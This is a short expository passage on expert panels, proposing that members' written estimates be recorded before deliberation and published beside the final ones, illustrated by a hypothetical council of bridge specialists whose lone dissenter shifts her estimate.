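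A panel could record both beliefs by asking its members for written estimates before they first meet and publishing them alongside the final ones. Suppose the council had done this with its twelve bridge specialists, and the one who disagreed with the other eleven had started at 60% and finished at 12%. The final estimates alone would look like a consensus, but with both sets the council would know to ask her why she had changed hers. If a colleague had told her about the unrecorded repair, the council would have a better reason to keep the bridge open. If she had only grown tired of being outnumbered, it should pay for another inspection.
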